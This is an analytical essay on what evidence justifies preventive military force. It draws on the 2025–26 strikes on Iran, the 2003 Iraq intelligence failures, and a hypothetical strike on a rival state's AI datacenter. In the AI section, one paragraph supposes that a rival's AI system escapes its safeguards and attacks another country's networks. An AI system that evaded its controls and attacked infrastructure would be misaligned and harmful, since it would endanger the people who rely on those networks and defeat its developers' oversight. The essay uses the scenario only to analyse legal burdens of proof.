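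### Taking the evidence to the Security Council

In 2004 a UN High-level Panel considered threats that are real but not imminent, such as a hostile state acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons. It accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack if the response is proportionate and nothing else would deflect the attack. If the threat is not yet imminent, the panel said, a state with good arguments for preventive force and "good evidence to support them" should go to the Security Council, which can authorise it. The Council should then look for credible evidence of both capability and specific intent, and ask whether force is the only reasonable response.

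The panel reasoned that if the Council refuses, there will "by definition" be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then to consider force again. It thought a unilateral right to strike preventively was too dangerous because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

The phrase "by definition" holds only if imminence is measured by time alone. If B will not be ready to attack for a year but will move its system beyond A's reach next week, A still doesn't have time for lengthy diplomacy. The panel also conceded that the Council's decisions had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive, though it wanted to reform the Council rather than bypass it. If B is a permanent member, it can veto A's proposal whatever the evidence.

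Going to the Council would still help with proof. Other governments could question A's evidence while the datacenter was still standing, and B could offer an explanation or let inspectors in. Even a vetoed proposal would leave a dated record of what A claimed to know before it attacked. But B would learn of A's suspicions and could hide the project, so a state that relies on surprise will be reluctant to go.

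### The evidence for striking Iran in 2025

The United States and Israel attacked Iran twice in nine months, and both campaigns led to public arguments over what the attackers had proved. Israel began the first campaign on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. On 27 June it told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel, to neutralise the threat from Iran's nuclear program.

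The evidence of capability was fairly good. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had reported in May that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons producing such highly enriched uranium. By June Iran had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 percent and could have reached the 90 percent used in weapons within days. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*, a legal defence of the 2026 campaign, quotes these figures from news reports.

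The evidence of intent was weaker. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that American agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Iran's UN ambassador relied on this assessment in *Letter dated 30 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (Iran's Mission to the United Nations, 2025). He also claimed that the latest IAEA report substantiated no breach of Iran's safeguards obligations, the rules that let inspectors check its nuclear material. His account was one-sided, because the IAEA's board had voted on 12 June to declare Iran in breach. But a state can break inspection rules without having decided to build a bomb, and even building one would not prove that it had decided to use it.

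The two sides also disagreed over whether Israel and the United States had run out of other options. The United States wrote in its letter that peaceful measures were exhausted. Iran's ambassador replied that the next round of talks had been set for 15 June, two days after Israel attacked.

Lawyers disagreed about whether these facts made Israel's operation lawful. Milanovic called it "almost certainly illegal" on what was then known. *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Lieber Institute) defends it as a lawful response to an imminent attack, while *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Lieber Institute, 2025) takes the opposite view. D'Alessandra (2026) writes in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* that the attackers seemed to be making a last-window argument. That test suited their evidence best because they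 could document how near Iran was to having material for a bomb but had no date for an attack.

### The evidence for striking Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, and the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Michael Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, wrote in the Article 51 letter that any analysis of imminence must account for Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct" (U.S. Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative*, 2026).

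Most of the facts he offered were about the past. He listed the seizure of the US embassy in 1979, several bombings, and over 100 attacks by Iran's Revolutionary Guards and their partners on American personnel and facilities between 2021 and 2024. His main claim about the present was that Iran had "massively expanded" its ballistic missile production since June 2025 to shield its efforts to rebuild its nuclear program. He gave no production figures, cited no intelligence assessment, and described no particular attack that Iran was about to launch.

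Six weeks later the State Department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a longer defence, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that the United States and Israel were already in an armed conflict with Iran when the campaign began, and that the conflict had not ended after the strikes of June 2025. On this theory neither country had to prove that a new attack was coming, and Rubinstein wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He cited the same history, along with Iran's missile and drone barrages against Israel in April and October 2024.

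The change of theory made the evidence much easier to supply. Rubinstein could point to past attacks instead of having to predict a future one. He still had to show that Iran was responsible for them and that the conflict was continuing. For the second point, he relied on failed negotiations, the lack of any agreement to end hostilities, and media reports that all sides were planning for more fighting.

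Finucane challenges these facts in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026). Rubinstein said that the parties had made no unilateral declarations ending hostilities, but President Trump had announced the war's "Official END" in June 2025, and in October the State Department had listed it among the wars he had ended. These statements resemble the admissions against interest to which the International Court of Justice gave particular weight in *Nicaragua*. Finucane also notes that Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States after June 2025, and that both Iranian barrages in 2024 followed Israeli attacks.

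His legal objection is that an existing armed conflict does not make later force lawful. Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014, but nobody would accept that as a justification for Russia's 2022 invasion. The theory's defenders answer that a state does not need a new justification for every strike once its right of self-defence has begun. Law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie argue that Iran's attacks over several years had triggered that right, and that it lasts until Iran loses the will or capacity to continue them. If they are right about the law, much of the argument over imminence becomes unnecessary, but they must still show that Iran is legally responsible for a chain of attacks.

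Rubinstein did not abandon imminence altogether. In a footnote he argued that the "last effective opportunity" to defend people from an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran obtained a nuclear weapon and the means to deliver it. He also counted repeated threats to destroy other states as evidence of intent, although Iran's ambassador had dismissed such slogans in 2025 as legally irrelevant. The threats are some evidence of intent, but Iranian leaders had been calling for Israel's destruction for decades, so they cannot explain why an attack had become close in February 2026.

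He also wrote that secret weapons development increases the danger, because other states may not have the intelligence to protect themselves in time. That is true and a good reason to worry, but it is not evidence of what a secret program contains. A state that treats its own ignorance as proof in effect shifts the burden of proof to its rival.

### What other officials said

Several official statements did not fit the public case. Trump had claimed that the June 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, while Rubinstein wrote of "accelerated nuclear development". Shortly before the 2026 war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was not then enriching uranium but was trying to reach the point where it could. Trump warned in his State of the Union address that Iranian missiles could soon reach the United States. In mid-March, D'Alessandra reports, Gabbard told Congress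 that Iran could begin to develop intercontinental missiles before 2035 if it chose to.

Members of Congress who attended intelligence briefings said they had seen no evidence of an imminent threat, according to Finucane. The director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March and wrote that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation". These statements deserve weight because the speakers had access to secret material, but they do not settle the matter. The briefings may be incomplete, and the speakers may have been using different definitions of imminence. Someone who thinks an imminent attack must be days away could deny that a threat is imminent when a lawyer who applies the last window of opportunity test would say it is.

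The IAEA could no longer answer the most important factual question, because Iran had expelled its inspectors shortly after the American strikes of June 2025. On 2 March 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, assumed that the enriched uranium was still at Isfahan but could not say for sure. The first campaign had damaged the facilities, but it had also deprived outsiders of their best view of the material that mattered most. That helps the attackers' case in one way, because missing uranium is alarming, but it also left them with less evidence about what Iran was doing with it.

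Defenders of the 2026 campaign had a more specific argument than the official letter's for why this was the last window to act. Rubio said on 2 March that in "about a year or a year and a half" Iran would cross a "line of immunity", meaning it would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could stop its nuclear program. *Three independent justifications* adds that Iran had lost more than 70 air defence systems and radar units in the 2025 war and was trying to buy replacements. A campaign in early 2026 would therefore be easier, and perhaps safer for civilians, than a later one.

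The argument is coherent and uses the kind of facts the test calls for. But Rubio's estimate suggests the window would have stayed open for at least several more months, so talks could have continued. Omani mediators said just before the attack that technical discussions were due the following week. Weak air defences show that a strike would be easy, but they are little evidence that Iran was about to attack anyone. A state may well strike when its rival is weakest, even if it would have later chances to defend itself.

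Rubio gave another reason on the same day but later retracted it. He said Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then retaliate against American forces. His prediction of retaliation was better founded than most claims of imminence, since Iran did hit American targets in the region after the campaign began. But proving that an attack will follow your own side's attack does not establish self-defence. Eliav Lieblich, a legal scholar whom D'Alessandra quotes, argues that a state must first withdraw from the plan and use its influence to stop its ally.

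The 2025 case was better documented than the 2026 case. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, Israeli scholars who had treated the nuclear threat's imminence as an important factor in 2025, found Israel's position harder to defend in 2026 because the June strikes had set the program back. No public evidence from either campaign shows a planned Iranian attack with a date and a target, so neither meets the narrow test. Independent measurements of uranium at least supported the last-window case for 2025. The case for 2026 depended more on missile production that the government did not quantify, and on a deadline that Rubio placed a year or more away. Secret intelligence might change this assessment, but the government has to persuade others with the evidence it is willing to disclose.

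The legal argument continued after a ceasefire paused the fighting on 8 April. That month, more than 100 international law experts warned that the American strikes violated the UN Charter, and Corn and three colleagues published a reply. Just Security's *The Iran–Israel–United States Armed Conflict In Focus Syllabus Supplement* (2026), a reading list from August, includes both.

### Applying the tests to an AI program

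The lawyers in the Iran dispute were writing about missiles and uranium, so applying their tests to a datacenter requires extrapolation. The first difficulty is capability, because computing power has no threshold like the ones for uranium enrichment. Most non-military uses do not need uranium enriched to 60 percent, so finding some is some evidence of a military purpose. But a system that finds flaws in software can help B repair its own networks or break into A's, and the chips and electricity would look the same in both cases.

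A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often in dangerous projects than in harmless ones. Suppose 95 percent of projects planning attacks have a system that can write malicious code, and so do 90 percent of harmless projects at the same technical level. Finding that ability multiplies the odds that B is planning an attack by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the odds were 1 to 9 before, the probability rises from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. A may have learned a lot about how much damage B could do, but almost nothing about whether B will attack.

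A would have to look elsewhere for evidence of intent, such as a contract with B's cyber command, a copy of A's grid software in the training environment, or an order to prepare an operation. Even these might show only contingency planning, which armed forces do all the time. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that states will see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat is mostly about capability. It might explain A's fear, but the American position in 1981 was that capability alone did not justify force.

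The feared loss of control is even harder to fit into self-defence. If B's system escapes and attacks A's networks, nobody in B's government will have decided to attack, so there will be no order for A to intercept. A would have to use test results, design documents and expert forecasts to prove that B's safeguards were likely to fail and that the system would then do serious harm. B's leaders might sincerely reject those forecasts, or accept them and want to fix the problem. A's lawyers would also have to explain how an accident that B was trying to prevent could count as an armed attack by B, which none of the three views of imminence covers.

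The Security Council route suits this danger better, at least in principle. The High-level Panel read the Council's powers as covering any threat to international peace, present or distant, including one that arises from an omission. A could therefore ask the Council to act on evidence of dangerous negligence, without proving hostile intent under Article 51. But the panel also told the Council to consider specific intent, so A would have to argue that doing so makes no sense for an accident.

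B's engineers may work faster than A's investigators. Suppose A sees a 20 percent chance that B's project is dangerous and needs six months to find out for certain. Suppose also that each month brings a 5 percent chance that B will put the system beyond A's reach, for example by copying it to secret sites. The chance that B does this within the six months is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 percent.

Waiting goes wrong only if the project is dangerous and the window closes, which has a probability of about 5.3 percent (0.20 × 0.265). Striking now has an 80 percent chance of hitting a harmless project. With C and L as before, for the harm of striking a harmless project and of sparing a dangerous one, striking now does less expected harm only if

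0.80C < 0.053L

so L must be more than about 15 times C. If A's only alternative were to do nothing forever, the condition would be 0.80C < 0.20L, and L would have to be only 4 times C. The chance to investigate makes an immediate strike much harder to justify.

Faster progress weakens that conclusion. If the chance of losing the window were 30 percent a month, it would close within six months with a probability of about 88 percent, and L would need to be only about 4.5 times C. Waiting would then be little better than doing nothing. (The calculation assumes that a strike always works while the window is open, that the project does no harm during the six months, and that the window is equally likely to close on a dangerous project and a harmless one.)

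So A could reasonably argue for acting on incomplete evidence, but only if it could show that the window was closing at something like 30 percent a month rather than 5. To show that, A would need evidence it would be reluctant to publish about B's schedule and plans for copying the system, and about the limits of A's own cyberweapons.

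## Why the public case for the 2003 Iraq war failed

The United States and Britain disclosed an unusual amount of intelligence before they invaded Iraq in March 2003. They accused Saddam Hussein's government of hiding chemical and biological weapons and of rebuilding a nuclear weapons program, and almost all of their important claims turned out to be wrong.

The American and British governments based their legal case mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions, so it did not depend on an imminent Iraqi attack. The American letter to the Council of 20 March 2003 also mentioned defending the United States. Lord Goldsmith, Britain's Attorney General, had advised Tony Blair that self-defence required some degree of imminence, and that international law recognised no broader right to pre-empt future dangers (Goldsmith (2003), in *The Attorney-General’s advice of 7 March*).

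### Making Iraq account for its weapons

The British and American legal argument relied on three UN Security Council resolutions. In resolution 678 of 1990, the Council authorised states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area. In resolution 687 of 1991, it set the terms of the ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and let inspectors check. Britain and the United States held that the ceasefire suspended the authority to use force but did not end it, so a serious enough breach could revive it. In resolution 1441 of November 2002, the Council found Iraq in "material breach", gave it a "final opportunity" to comply and demanded a complete declaration of its weapons programs. Under that resolution, lies in the declaration and failure to cooperate fully would be a further breach.

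On this theory Britain and the United States had to prove only that Iraq had failed to account for its banned weapons, not that it still had them or was about to attack anyone. Iraq had admitted making about 8,500 litres of anthrax before 1991, for example, and said that it had destroyed all of it in the summer of 1991. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council in January 2003 that he had seen no convincing evidence of the destruction. That lack of evidence could count against Iraq under the resolutions even if the anthrax no longer existed.

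Iraq appeared to carry the burden of proof, and the Council had good reason to put it there. Iraq had lost a war of aggression, accepted the ceasefire terms and then hidden much of its weapons work from inspectors until 1995. But Iraq's duty to account for old weapons did not make it more likely that they existed. A government that destroys anthrax in secret and keeps poor records will have trouble proving that the anthrax is gone. Blix warned the Council on 14 February that it "must not jump to the conclusion" that the missing items existed.

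In 2004 President Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out why the intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction had been wrong. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq (2005) concluded that analysts had required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. The commissioners accepted that American policy put the burden of proof on Iraq, but thought that analysts should have used a more objective test. Some of the CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, used the same reasoning in public when he told the UN Security Council, "We have no indication that Saddam Hussein has ever abandoned his nuclear-weapons program" (PBS, 2003).

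The two allies also disagreed about who could decide that Iraq had broken the terms. Britain had always held that only the Security Council could. The United States thought a breach was an objective fact that any state could assess for itself, and Goldsmith knew of no other government that agreed. He found resolution 1441 unclear on whether the Council had to make another decision before anyone used force. American officials assured him that France had knowingly accepted a text that required only a discussion, but he had little hard evidence beyond a couple of telegrams.

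On 7 March 2003, Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, advised Tony Blair that there was a "reasonable case" for going to war without another UN Security Council resolution. He warned that a court might well disagree and said the safest course was to obtain another resolution. The argument for going without one would work only if Britain could show "hard evidence of non-compliance and non-cooperation". Goldsmith said the inspectors' views would be highly significant, and that in light of their latest reports Blair should consider extremely carefully whether the evidence was compelling enough.

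Goldsmith's position became firmer over the next week, but nobody gave him better evidence. On 13 March he decided that the "better view" was that war would be lawful. According to *Advice on the legal basis for military action* (2016), from Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, Goldsmith's office wrote to Downing Street on 14 March that strong evidence of Iraq's failure to comply was an essential part of the legal basis. Blair's office replied the next day that it was Blair's "unequivocal view" that Iraq was in further breach. The inquiry could not establish what specific grounds Blair had relied on.

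Goldsmith gave Parliament the short version of the argument on 17 March and left out his earlier doubts. The Irish Times' *Lord Goldsmith sets out his advice on legality of action against Iraq* summarises his answer. The next day, the barristers Rabinder Singh and Charlotte Kilroy published the opposite opinion, as MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq* (2003) records. They thought an attack without a new resolution would break international law.

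A state that wanted to attack a foreign AI program could not easily rely on this theory. The UN Security Council has never ordered any country to account for its AI systems, and a permanent member could veto such an order. Without an order, the target state would have no duty to account for its datacenters, and the attacking state would carry the whole burden of proof.

### The aluminium tubes

Most of the case was in three documents: a British dossier of 24 September 2002, a secret American National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, and the text of Powell's speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

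The nuclear claim rested chiefly on aluminium tubes. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy a large number of them, made from a high-strength alloy, and obtained samples after a shipment was seized. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Without the tubes, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

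The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought that the tubes were too narrow and thick-walled to make good centrifuges, and that Iraq more likely wanted them for 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed. The tubes were made of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

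The army's specialists in conventional weapons reassured the CIA by judging the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The army's two main rocket analysts later told the WMD Commission that they had not known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

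All the agencies agreed that Iraq *could* use the tubes in centrifuges, and the CIA emphasised this when it briefed senior officials. But this was weak evidence if the tubes were better suited to rockets. The size of the order was also odd. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, when 10,000 to 14,000 of this type would have been enough to make one nuclear weapon a year. In the October estimate, analysts treated a price of up to $17.50 per tube as a sign of high priority, although an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a less precise version.

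Powell (2003), in *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, admitted that experts disagreed about the tubes. He then said that, as an old soldier, he found it strange that Iraq would make rockets to much finer tolerances than the United States did. The Energy Department's mundane explanation was that inexperienced engineers often set needlessly strict specifications when they copy a design.

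After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons, found that rockets best explained Iraq's attempts to import aluminum tubes. Some of the evidence still looked strange, because shortly before the war Iraq had accepted lower-quality, domestically made tubes for its rockets while still trying to import the precise ones. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic confusion and engineers' fear of their superiors. A careful analyst in 2002 could therefore have had real suspicions, but should still have thought rockets more likely.

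### The mobile laboratories

The evidence for a biological weapons program came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He sought asylum in Germany and said Iraq had fitted out trucks to make germ weapons. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him but passed its notes to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001 and never tried to check whether he was honest. DIA officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought validating sources was the analysts' job.

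His story was easy to believe. Mobile factories would explain why inspectors had found nothing, his descriptions were technically detailed, and American contractors confirmed that the design would work. None of this showed that Iraq had built such a factory. Aerial or satellite images contradicted him by showing a wall across the route he said the trucks took, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool them.

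Doubts about Curveball began early. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he was badly hungover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his story but found some of his behaviour typical of fabricators. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling him said over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be inventing things, and that the service would deny this if asked.

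At a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002, an operations officer argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the government should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that his reporting was detailed, accurate and corroborated, and the analyst won. The division chief says he warned both the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and its director, George Tenet, before Powell's speech. McLaughlin did not remember being warned, and Tenet denied discussing Curveball with him. The WMD Commission was confident that some doubts had reached McLaughlin but found no evidence that anyone passed them to Powell, who spent days trying to remove weak material from his speech.

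Powell told the Council, "There can be no doubt that Saddam Hussein has biological weapons," RFE/RL reported. He cited an eyewitness, Curveball, and three other sources who seemed to support Curveball's account. The first was a defector. The DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report. A DIA official who knew this attended the preparatory meetings but did not realise that the speech used his information. The second source withdrew his story in October 2003. The third had supplied a single report through a foreign service, and the Americans never learned who the source was.

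Iraq's ambassador had seven minutes to answer Powell's 90-minute presentation, as he complained in a letter to the UN (Aldouri, 2003). More time would not have helped him much, because he could not question anonymous witnesses.

Investigators discredited Curveball's story once they could check it in Iraq. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program began. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he said an accident had killed twelve workers at his site. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004. He could not explain a wall that blocked the route he said the mobile laboratories used at the site, and in May the agency withdrew all his reports. Coalition forces had found two trailers that at first looked like the laboratories he had described, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

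### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. The CIA sent a retired ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to investigate, and his trip produced evidence that both people who believed the report and people who doubted it could cite. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson that he knew of no such contract, but also that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium.

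The British government wrote in its September dossier that Iraq had sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa". In October an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome what looked like a contract for the uranium and related papers. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted that the papers were genuine. CIA analysts did not get copies for months and kept repeating the claim to senior officials without mentioning the bureau's doubts.

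President Bush used the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003 and attributed it to the British. Powell left it out of his speech eight days later. The IAEA recognised the documents describing a uranium sale by Niger as forgeries as soon as it examined them. They contained forged signatures, wrong job titles and a reference to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Checking that date against a calendar would have exposed the error in October 2002. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council about the forgeries on 7 March 2003, and the CIA withdrew the original reports about a month later.

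Britain never withdrew its version of the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service who led a British review in 2004, judged the claim well founded because it rested on other intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. The former head of Iraq's enrichment program said the visit was only to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. In 2001 an Iraqi embassy turned down a Ugandan businessman's offer of uranium because of the sanctions. Britain may have had reasonable grounds for its claim in 2002, as Butler concluded, but nobody has publicly shown that the claim was true.

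### The 45-minute claim

In the September dossier, the British government also told the public that Iraq could have some chemical or biological weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. Blair repeated this in his foreword. Some newspapers took it to mean that Iraq could hit British bases in Cyprus with missiles.

The claim came from a single report by MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, which had received it second-hand. Intelligence officials understood it to be about battlefield weapons, such as shells or mortar rounds, which could not have reached Cyprus. The dossier did not explain this. Blair told Parliament in 2004 that when MPs voted for war, he had not known the claim was about battlefield weapons.

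Specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff had objected to the dossier's wording before publication. Brian Jones, who led the team on chemical and biological weapons, put his reservations in writing. His superiors reassured him that another report supported the dossier's claims about chemical weapons, but it was too secret for his team to see. MI6 withdrew that report in July 2003. Butler thought that the experts should have seen it, and that the government should not have published the 45-minute claim without explaining what kind of weapons it referred to. MI6 also withdrew the report behind the 45-minute claim in 2004.

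The British government's claim that Iraq could fire chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order became notorious in Britain, but Powell did not use it at the United Nations and it made little difference to the legal argument. Even if true, it would have shown how quickly Iraq could fire a weapon, not that Iraq meant to.

### What the inspectors and the Iraq Survey Group found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after four years away. Hans Blix's team carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it left on 18 March 2003. The IAEA, which handled nuclear matters, had made another 218 inspections at 141 sites by 7 March.

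UN inspectors found some violations in Iraq. Blix's team discovered a small number of empty chemical warheads, and Iraq had built missiles that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres. By 7 March, Iraq had destroyed 34 of these missiles under supervision. Blix told the Security Council that day that Iraq was cooperating more actively, though not immediately or unconditionally, and that his team had found no evidence of banned mobile laboratories. He expected the remaining disarmament tasks to take months. ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear program.

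The Independent reported that Blix had also expressed doubts about some of the intelligence Britain and the United States gave his inspectors. This should have worried both governments, because when inspectors follow a tip and find nothing, they have reason to doubt its source as well as the claim.

Powell (2003) replied on 7 March that the IAEA had been days away from clearing Iraq in 1991, just before the world learned that Iraq had a large nuclear program. The warning was reasonable, but it showed only that inspectors could be wrong, and by 2003 they had years of records and samples from the old program to compare with what they saw. Goldsmith sent his advice about hard evidence the same day. The inspectors had given Blair decent evidence that Iraq's cooperation was incomplete, but very little evidence that it had the weapons he was describing to the public. The Iraq Inquiry later concluded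 that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options.

The Iraq Survey Group had free access to the country and to captured officials, and it published its main report in 2004. As the WMD Commission summarises it, the group concluded that Iraq had

- ended its nuclear program in 1991
- destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, with no credible sign of later production
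- destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and done no research on such agents for military purposes after 1996.

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Saddam Hussein had never given up his intention to resume chemical weapons work once the UN lifted sanctions and conditions were favourable, and it saw signs that he was still interested in a nuclear program. Supporters of the war have fairly pointed to these findings. But the group found no written plan for reviving the programs, and Iraq's ability to restart the nuclear one had steadily decayed. An intention to build weapons someday, if sanctions ended, does not amount to an imminent attack, and it was not what the American and British governments had told the Security Council.

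Saddam's conflicting aims help explain why he looked guilty. He got rid of the weapons to win relief from sanctions, but he kept obstructing inspectors and leaving people unsure whether he still had them because he also wanted to look strong at home and abroad. Only a handful of his closest advisers knew about some of these decisions. The commissioners did not blame analysts for failing to discover the decisions, but did blame them for never seriously considering that Iraq might be telling the truth.

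### How the analysts went wrong

The commission concluded that American intelligence was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. The US Senate's intelligence committee and Lord Butler's review had reported in July 2004, and the Iraq Inquiry followed in 2016. The four bodies disagreed on some points but described similar mistakes.

Analysts counted one source several times. In the October estimate they attributed the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources", although Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and two of the other sources had supplied one each. Analysts often could not tell from CIA reports whether a series of stories came from one person or several. Allied services also exchanged conclusions without naming their sources, so a government could hear its own informant's story from an ally. This is one reason so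 many Western services agreed about Iraq.

Senior officials could add to the repetition without meaning to. When a minister asked about a report, analysts often answered in another briefing paper that also went to other officials. Readers of the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence summary for the White House, saw article after article on the same subject and could easily mistake them for growing evidence.

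Analysts used old assumptions as evidence for new conclusions, a practice that the Senate committee and the commission both called "layering". They estimated that Iraq had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons, basing this largely on gaps in its old accounts and on what its factories could produce. They then concluded that Iraq had made much of this stockpile in the past year, because satellite images seemed to show trucks moving chemical weapons between depots.

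Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 70 percent chance that the trucks carried chemical weapons and, if they did, a 70 percent chance that Iraq had made the weapons recently. The chance that both were true is 49 percent, but an analyst who treats the first as settled will report 70 percent. With a third step of the same kind, the chance falls to 34 percent, but an analyst who treats the first two as settled will still report 70 percent.

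Reports about one kind of weapon also weakened doubts about another. One senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little of a chemical weapons program. Curveball's reports about trucks that made biological weapons reversed that shift, because the analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

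The United States more than doubled its imagery of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002. Analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown, so when they saw more activity in the pictures, they concluded that Iraq was doing more. Much of the apparent increase may have come from taking more pictures.

The American and British governments left out important caveats when they presented the intelligence to the public. American analysts had written in the secret estimate that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear program than before the 1991 war, but they put this on page 13, after twice stating that Iraq was rebuilding the program. The unclassified version that the CIA published in October 2002 left out many phrases such as "we judge" and hid which agencies dissented. The Senate committee found that this misrepresented the analysts' views to the public. In Britain, Butler found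 that the dossier went to the outer limits of the available intelligence and did not make its weaknesses clear. Blair wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Inquiry found that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt, and that intelligence chiefs should have told him so.

Some ordinary words were also misleading. Analysts had described Curveball as "credible", by which they apparently meant only that his story was technically possible. Most readers would take it to mean that he was trustworthy.

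Analysts treated missing evidence as evidence of concealment. A CIA memorandum said that years of fruitless searches for the mobile laboratories "indicate they are well hidden". When Iraq said that the aluminium tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. According to the WMD Commission, this reasoning produced a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

A little arithmetic shows what the searches should have done. Suppose that an analyst starts out 80 percent sure that the laboratories exist, and that each search would find them 30 percent of the time if they did. The chance that five independent searches all miss real laboratories is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. If the laboratories do not exist, all five searches are certain to find nothing. After five failures, the probability that they exist is therefore

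(0.80 × 0.17) / (0.80 × 0.17 + 0.20 × 1) ≈ 40 percent

If Iraq hid things so well that each search had only a 5 percent chance of success, the failed searches would still lower the probability that the laboratories existed, from 80 to about 76 percent. The analysts could reasonably have said that they learned little from the searches because Iraq was skilled at concealment, but not that the failures were evidence that the laboratories existed.

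American intelligence analysts had a specific reason for overrating Iraq's skill at hiding weapons programs. They had badly underestimated its nuclear program before the 1991 war, and in 1995 they learned that its biological program had been much larger than they thought. By 2002 they feared another such surprise. They had learned from missing real programs but then made a large error in the other direction, because they had no rule for deciding when a lack of evidence should make them less sure that Iraq had weapons.

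### Whether governments pressed for the answer

The inquiries found little direct evidence that politicians had ordered analysts to change their conclusions. But some inquiries could not examine how politicians used those conclusions, and critics have argued ever since about how much those inquiries left out.

| Inquiry | Pressure on the assessments | Public use of the intelligence |
|---|---|---|
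| Senate committee, 2004 | No evidence that officials coerced analysts | Left for a second phase |
| Butler, 2004 | No evidence that policy had pulled the assessments in any direction | The dossier lacked important warnings |
| WMD Commission, 2005 | No evidence of political pressure | Outside its authority |
| Senate committee, 2008 | Not its subject | Some statements had support but hid disagreements; others, notably on links to al-Qaeda, lacked support |
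| Iraq Inquiry, 2016 | No evidence that Downing Street improperly influenced the dossier's text | Claims made with unjustified certainty |

The commission said it had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence, according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that readers therefore could not tell whether the White House had pushed the agencies too much or too little. Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, complained that the committee's 2004 report did not fully explain the "intense pressure" under which analysts had worked.

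The best-known evidence of pressure is the minute of a Downing Street meeting on 23 July 2002. It records the head of MI6, who had just returned from Washington, as reporting that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The remark is striking from someone so senior, but it summarizes his impressions and gives no example of an analyst who changed a judgment.

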